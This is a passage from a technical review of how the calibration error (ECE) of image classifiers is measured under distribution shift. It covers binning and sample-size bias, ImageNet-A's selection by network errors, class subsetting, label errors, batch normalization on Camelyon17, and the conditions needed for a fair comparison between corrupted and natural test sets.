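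The correlation of 0.857 that Laugros and colleagues found between ImageNet-C and ImageNetV2 is not directly comparable with the 0.24 reported by Taori and colleagues. The two studies used different networks. Laugros and colleagues also correlated the raw loss of accuracy, while Taori and colleagues first removed the part of accuracy under shift that clean accuracy predicts. A high correlation in raw losses therefore does not show that a chosen suite of corruptions adds information beyond a test on clean images.

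Laugros and colleagues did not measure calibration, and their categories of corruption may not suit it. Two kinds of blur could reduce accuracy in the same networks but affect confidence differently. A calibration version of their method would measure the change in the confidence gap instead of the loss of accuracy, regroup the corruptions accordingly, and test whether the resulting suites predict the gap on natural images not used in the selection.

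## Weaknesses of natural test sets as measures of calibration

Choosing corruptions by how well they predict natural results makes sense only if the natural results are accurate. An ECE measured on ImageNet-A or Camelyon17 depends on the model, but also on how many pictures the set has, how its makers chose and labelled them, and which classes the evaluator scored. Some apparent ranking reversals may come from these choices, though when the two kinds of test disagree, most readers will trust the natural one because its pictures are real.

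### Bins and small samples

Minderer and colleagues explain that the usual estimate of ECE has two biases, which work in opposite directions. One comes from binning, which lowers the estimate. Suppose 100 predictions with confidence 0.70 are right 80% of the time, and 100 with confidence 0.80 are right 70% of the time. The true calibration error is 0.10, but a bin that holds all 200 has a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.75, so its measured error is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) includes a short proof that binning alone cannot make a model look worse calibrated than it is.

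Chance raises the estimate. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 predictions with confidence 0.70, about 14 should be right, but 12 or 16 would be unsurprising. Either result adds a difference of 0.10, and because ECE uses absolute values, these differences never cancel between bins. With $n$ images in $M$ bins of equal size and an accuracy of $p$ in each bin, a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about

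$$\sqrt{\frac{2M\,p(1-p)}{\pi n}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a model whose confidences all lie close to 0.70.

| Test set | Images | ECE from chance, 15 bins | ECE from chance, 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1, smaller version | 2,000 | 0.032 | 0.082 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.037 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet-C, one type at one severity | 50,000 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

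The four Vision Transformers that Mukhoti and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2 had ECEs within 0.009 of each other. Chance adds less to the ECE of a clearly miscalibrated model than to that of a well-calibrated one, and it adds similar amounts for models of similar accuracy, so it does not necessarily change their ranking.

It can do so when accuracies differ. For a version of ECE that squares the differences, Minderer and colleagues derive the bias in a bin with $n_i$ predictions as

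$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(C - A)}{n_i},$$

where $C$ is the confidence and $A$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance is largest when about half of the answers are right, so the bias is usually smaller for more accurate models. This is how the number of bins reversed the relation between accuracy and ECE in their BiT models. In an invented example, model P has an accuracy of 0.90 and is overconfident by 0.03 in every bin. Model Q has an accuracy of 0.60 and is overconfident by 0.02.

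| Images | Bins | P's expected ECE | Q's expected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.030 | 0.023 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

Someone who used 100 bins on both 50,000 corrupted images and 10,000 natural ones would report that the models' ranking had reversed, although neither model's calibration had changed. On harder natural sets, chance also adds more to the measured calibration error as accuracy falls from 0.90 towards 0.50, even if the model stays perfectly calibrated.

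Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured these biases by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten real networks, so they knew the true calibration error, and then drew samples of different sizes. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, which makes comparisons after recalibration especially unreliable. Using the standard estimate with 15 bins of equal width, they chose the best of three recalibration methods for only three of the ten networks. Using their own estimate, they chose it for seven. Their estimate puts the same number of predictions in each bin and uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

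In another of their simulations, detecting a calibration error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 images. With fewer than 500, only errors above 0.10 were reliably detectable. ImageNet-A and the set of 2,929 retina scans from India each have fewer than 10,000 images.

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derived the number of bins that minimises their bound on the bias. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), that number is proportional to the cube root of the number of images. If 15 bins suit 7,500 images, about 28 would suit 50,000. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a recalibration function fitted on separate data. Its estimate of absolute calibration error is unbiased if that function gets the direction of the miscalibration right everywhere, which is easier than getting the size right.

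### Images chosen because a network failed

ImageNet-A's creators selected images based on a ResNet-50's errors and confidence. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) reports that they deleted images that the network misclassified with low confidence. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) describes the rule slightly differently, as requiring the network's confidence in the correct class to be below 15%.

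Keeping only the images that a model misclassified can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose three models each classify the same 1,000 photographs with confidence 0.80, and each is right on 800. If a tester keeps only the 200 that the first model got wrong, that model's accuracy on the test set is zero, while its confidence is still 0.80.

| Model | Errors among the 200 | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
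|---|---|---|---|
| The model used as the filter | 200 | 0 | +0.80 |
| A model with similar errors | 120 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| A model with unrelated errors | 40 | 0.80 | 0 |

All three models are perfectly calibrated on the original photographs, so their ranking on the filtered set reflects only how much each model's mistakes resemble the first model's.

Networks related to ResNet-50 share many of its errors. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), which introduced ImageNet-A, reports accuracies of 2.2% for ResNet-50, 4.7% for the 101-layer version and 6.1% for the 152-layer version. At such accuracies, the ECE is nearly the same as the mean confidence, so the least confident of these networks will look the best calibrated.

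Selection effects can also occur in a test set whose makers tried to avoid them. ImageNetV2's makers matched the new photographs to the old ones by how often workers agreed on the label, but they had to estimate that agreement from only a few workers per image. *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* (2023) cites an estimate by Engstrom and colleagues that the true drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 is less than 3.6%. The pretrained Swin-B that Pinto and colleagues tested lost 10 percentage points. If the estimate is right, much of the drop in accuracy comes from the matching procedure, and some of the change in ECE may too.

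### Scoring only some of the classes

An ImageNet model divides its confidence among 1,000 classes, but ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each contain only 200. An evaluator can keep all 1,000 classes, drop the other 800, or drop them and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For example, a hypothetical model shown a picture of a dog gives a probability of 0.50 to "wolf", which is not among the 200 classes, 0.30 to "dog", 0.15 to other classes among the 200, and 0.05 to the rest.

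| Treatment | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 classes | wolf | 0.50 |
| 200 classes, not rescaled | dog | 0.30 |
| 200 classes, rescaled | dog | 0.30/0.45 = 0.67 |

The treatment changes both the confidence and whether the answer is right. The procedure that Minderer and colleagues used for both sets amounts to rescaling. If $S$ is the set of remaining classes, Bayes' rule supports this choice:

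$$P(y \mid x,\, y \in S) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{k \in S} P(k \mid x)}.$$

A model's ECE can rise on ImageNet-R because the test has fewer classes, even if the drawings and sculptures have no effect. ECE checks only the top class, so a model can have a low ECE on all 1,000 classes but poor probabilities for its second and third choices. Some of those choices become its predictions when the other classes are removed. If a model gave the correct probability for every class, it would stay calibrated after classes were removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled, as long as nothing else about the test changed.

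Matching ObjectNet's labels to ImageNet's raises a similar problem, because one ObjectNet category may cover several ImageNet classes. If a model gives three kinds of chair probabilities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, its confidence in "chair" is 0.75 if the evaluator adds them up and 0.30 if the evaluator takes the highest. Accuracy can be the same either way, so readers cannot reproduce a paper's ECE if it reports only how it counted correct answers.

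### Wrong labels

When an image's label is wrong, the test counts a model's correct answer as a mistake. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Haolin Guo, 2026) uses two independent relabelings of ImageNet's validation photographs to study how common wrong labels are. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of the images according to the first relabeling and 15.7% according to the second. The two agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists another estimate, of about 20%.

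Test sets that keep only the images models get wrong tend to collect label errors. Of the 1,892 validation images that all of Guo's 66 classifiers missed, about 61% had a wrong label, and for 71%, at least one classifier had named something that was in the picture. On ImageNetV2, 67% of the images that all 66 missed had a wrong label.

Despite this filtering, ImageNet-A does not seem to be full of wrong labels. One person who labelled a sample without seeing the original labels found that about 10% of those labels were wrong (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%), which is no higher than in ordinary ImageNet. People had checked the images after the filtering, which may have kept the error rate down.

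Corruption suites keep the labels of the original photographs, so ImageNet-C contains the same label errors as the clean set. These errors matter most for calibration when their rate differs between the fitting data and the test set. Suppose a model is truly right 90% of the time. If 11% of the labels are wrong and the model never matches a wrong label, its measured accuracy is 80%. Temperature scaling on these labels lowers its mean confidence to about 80%. On a new set with only 2% wrong labels, its measured accuracy is 88%, so it looks underconfident by 8 percentage points even though the images are equally hard.

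A larger test set does not solve this problem. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, consider a task with two classes and an annotator who wrongly reports a disease with probability $a$ and correctly reports it with probability $b$. Among patients with a true disease rate of $m$, the share of positive labels is

$$a + (b - a)\,m.$$

If doctors label a healthy patient as ill with probability $a = 0.1$ and an ill patient as ill with probability $b = 0.9$, then among patients whose true risk is $m = 0.2$, the expected share labeled ill is 0.26. A model that correctly outputs 0.2 therefore seems to underestimate the risk by 0.06. Testing more patients does not remove this bias, and neither, in general, does a majority vote of several annotators. If doctors at two hospitals have different values of $a$ and $b$, a model's measured calibration will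 differ between the hospitals even when its true calibration is the same.

Hanada and Futami also tested this on real labels, and found that whether recalibration appeared to help depended on which labels they used. They took CIFAR-10 images that three people had each relabelled, and reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Recalibrating a model to the average of the three answers lowered its ECE against those answers but raised it against the original labels. Correcting for the annotators' estimated error rates reversed both changes.

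### Batch normalization in Camelyon17

Camelyon17 tests models on tissue from a new hospital, which sounds close to deployment. But Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the loss of performance there comes from batch normalization, a common component of neural networks. It subtracts a mean $\mu$ from each internal feature $x$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

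The network computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch during training, but at test time it normally uses averages saved from training. Suppose a feature that responds to staining had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the training hospitals. If the new hospital's darker stain raises the mean to 14, an average patch gets a normalized value of 2 instead of 0, and the later layers receive inputs unlike those they trained on.

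When Seligmann and colleagues used the mean and standard deviation of each test batch instead, the models performed equally well on the familiar hospitals and the new one. Calibration also improved, and the large variation between training runs shrank. They add that Camelyon17's makers had picked the most visually distinct images for the test, which would make this problem worse than at a typical hospital.

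The poor results reflect a real risk, because a difference in staining can affect a deployed system in the same way. But they are a weak basis for comparing calibration methods, since a method may look good only because its network lacks batch normalization or handles it differently. Computing normalization means from test batches also carries a risk that Camelyon17 doesn't reveal. Its batches contain roughly equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, while batches at a screening clinic would contain few tumours, which could itself change the means.

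### A ranking that depends on one setting

Even on a fixed set of real images, the ranking of models by ECE can depend on a minor training choice. *PRISM* (Koyun, 2026) compared eight large pretrained models on tissue images. Each model turned an image into a list of numbers, and Koyun trained a linear classifier on those numbers. One setting of the classifier controls how strongly training penalises large weights. Koyun fixed it at 1 for the main results, then tried 0.01, 0.1, 10 and 100 on three of the datasets.

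Koyun ranked the models by AUROC as well as by ECE. With two classes, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The table gives the mean Kendall coefficient between the original ranking and the rankings after each kind of change.

| What changed | Test data | Agreement by AUROC | Agreement by ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | familiar | 0.82 | 0.02 |
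| Small neural network instead of the linear classifier | familiar | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Penalty on large weights | shifted | 0.71 | 0.59 |

Changing the penalty almost completely reordered the ECE ranking on familiar data. A stronger penalty makes the raw scores smaller, which lowers confidence much as a high temperature does. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it changes little. The penalty experiments measured ECE before temperature scaling, which would probably have removed some of the differences. Most of the linear classifiers were underconfident, so the original ranking may partly reflect how well a penalty setting of 1 suited each model.

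The coefficient of 0.02 shows that a ranking of models can be specific to one training recipe, and the same caution applies to rankings on corrupted images. The coefficient does not show that rankings under natural shift are meaningless, because the ECE ranking was much more stable on shifted data.

### Natural test sets disagree with each other

Each natural test set is one draw from many possible shifts. A new hospital may have a different scanner, different patients or both, and a second new hospital may differ in other ways. Adding images from the first new hospital makes the estimate of calibration there more precise, but gives no information about calibration at the second.

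Koyun trained classifiers at each of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and tested them at the other four. Average ECE varied between test hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.043, about twice the variation between training hospitals. Even with unlimited images from each hospital, an average over five hospitals like these would have a standard error of about 0.043/√5 = 0.019.

Rankings also vary between natural test sets. Three experiments described earlier tested the same methods or networks on several natural sets and on corrupted images, so we can compare how well the natural sets agree with each other and with the corrupted images. The table gives average Kendall coefficients for rankings by ECE.

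| Experiment | Between natural sets | Between corrupted and natural sets |
|---|---|---|
| Seligmann and colleagues, six methods, strongest corruption | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Zhang and colleagues, seven training methods | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Mukhoti and colleagues, four Vision Transformers | 0.83 | 0.92 |

In the first two experiments, natural sets agreed better with each other than with the corruption suites, which supports the usual preference for natural tests. But in the first experiment, FMoW and RxRx1 agreed less with each other than the corrupted images did with iWildCam. In the third experiment, ImageNetV2 disagreed slightly with the corrupted images and just as much with every other natural set. The disagreement is stronger in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, where the rankings of recalibration methods on ImageNetV2 and Office-Home have a correlation coefficient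 of about −0.27, although the networks for those two tests were also trained differently.

Koyun found a similar disagreement between PCam and Camelyon17, both of which ask whether lymph node tissue contains tumour. The eight models ranked similarly by AUROC on the two datasets, with correlation coefficients from 0.50 to 0.79, but not by ECE after temperature scaling. Differences in image size and preparation may explain part of the disagreement.

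Two natural shifts can even lead to opposite advice. When Koyun moved classifiers between tasks with different definitions of the positive class, such as from a type of polyp to a tumour, more training labels made calibration worse in 28 of 32 cases. When only the hospital changed, they made it worse in 10 of 160. A temperature fitted on the original data raised ECE in 61% of cases when the task changed and 16% when only the hospital did. Koyun links the difference to the classifier's AUROC on the new data. More labels usually harmed calibration when it was below about 0.85 and usually helped when it was higher.

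### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To find out whether a difference between two tests comes from the kind of shift, a researcher has to keep the other conditions the same:

- Test the same trained networks on both sets of images, with the same resizing, cropping and normalization. Retraining a network for the natural test changes more than the images.
- Fit every recalibration method once, on the same held-out pictures, and leave the corrupted copies of those pictures out of the test. If one method also gets textures or unlabelled pictures from the new setting, the others should get them too.
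- Use the same calibration measure and the same list of classes. Reporting the confidence gap and the Brier score beside ECE helps, since neither depends on bins.
- Use the same bins and the same number of images. For a comparison with ImageNet-A, one can draw many random sets of 7,500 corrupted images and average their ECEs.
- Compare the tests at the same loss of accuracy.

The last condition usually requires interpolation, because corruptions come in only five severities. Suppose a natural shift lowers accuracy by 0.10 and leaves a confidence gap of +0.07. On corrupted images, severity 2 lowers accuracy by 0.08 with a gap of +0.03, and severity 3 lowers it by 0.14 with a gap of +0.06. A loss of 0.10 is a third of the way from severity 2 to severity 3, so the matching gap is about +0.04. The natural shift therefore leaves the network more overconfident than a corruption of equal difficulty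 would. Comparing the natural shift with severity 5 could suggest the opposite.

A researcher testing several networks also has to decide which network's accuracy to match. Matching each network separately gives the more robust ones stronger corruptions. If the researcher instead matches a single reference network, all the networks get the same images, but some lose more accuracy than others. Either choice can be reasonable if the researcher reports it.

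Differences in class mix can also distort measures of calibration. In Camelyon17, the tumour patches at each hospital come mostly from two or three slides. When Koyun tried to keep training and test slides apart, the share of tumour patches ranged from 0.1% to 83% between parts of the data, and ECE would largely have measured that difference. Koyun instead fixed the share at 50% everywhere, which meant that training and test patches from the same hospital could come from the same slide. This overlap makes results at the training hospitals look too good but does not affect tests at other hospitals.

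Existing comparisons only partly meet these conditions. Hekler and colleagues did not match the loss of accuracy, and *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* matched it for only one architecture.
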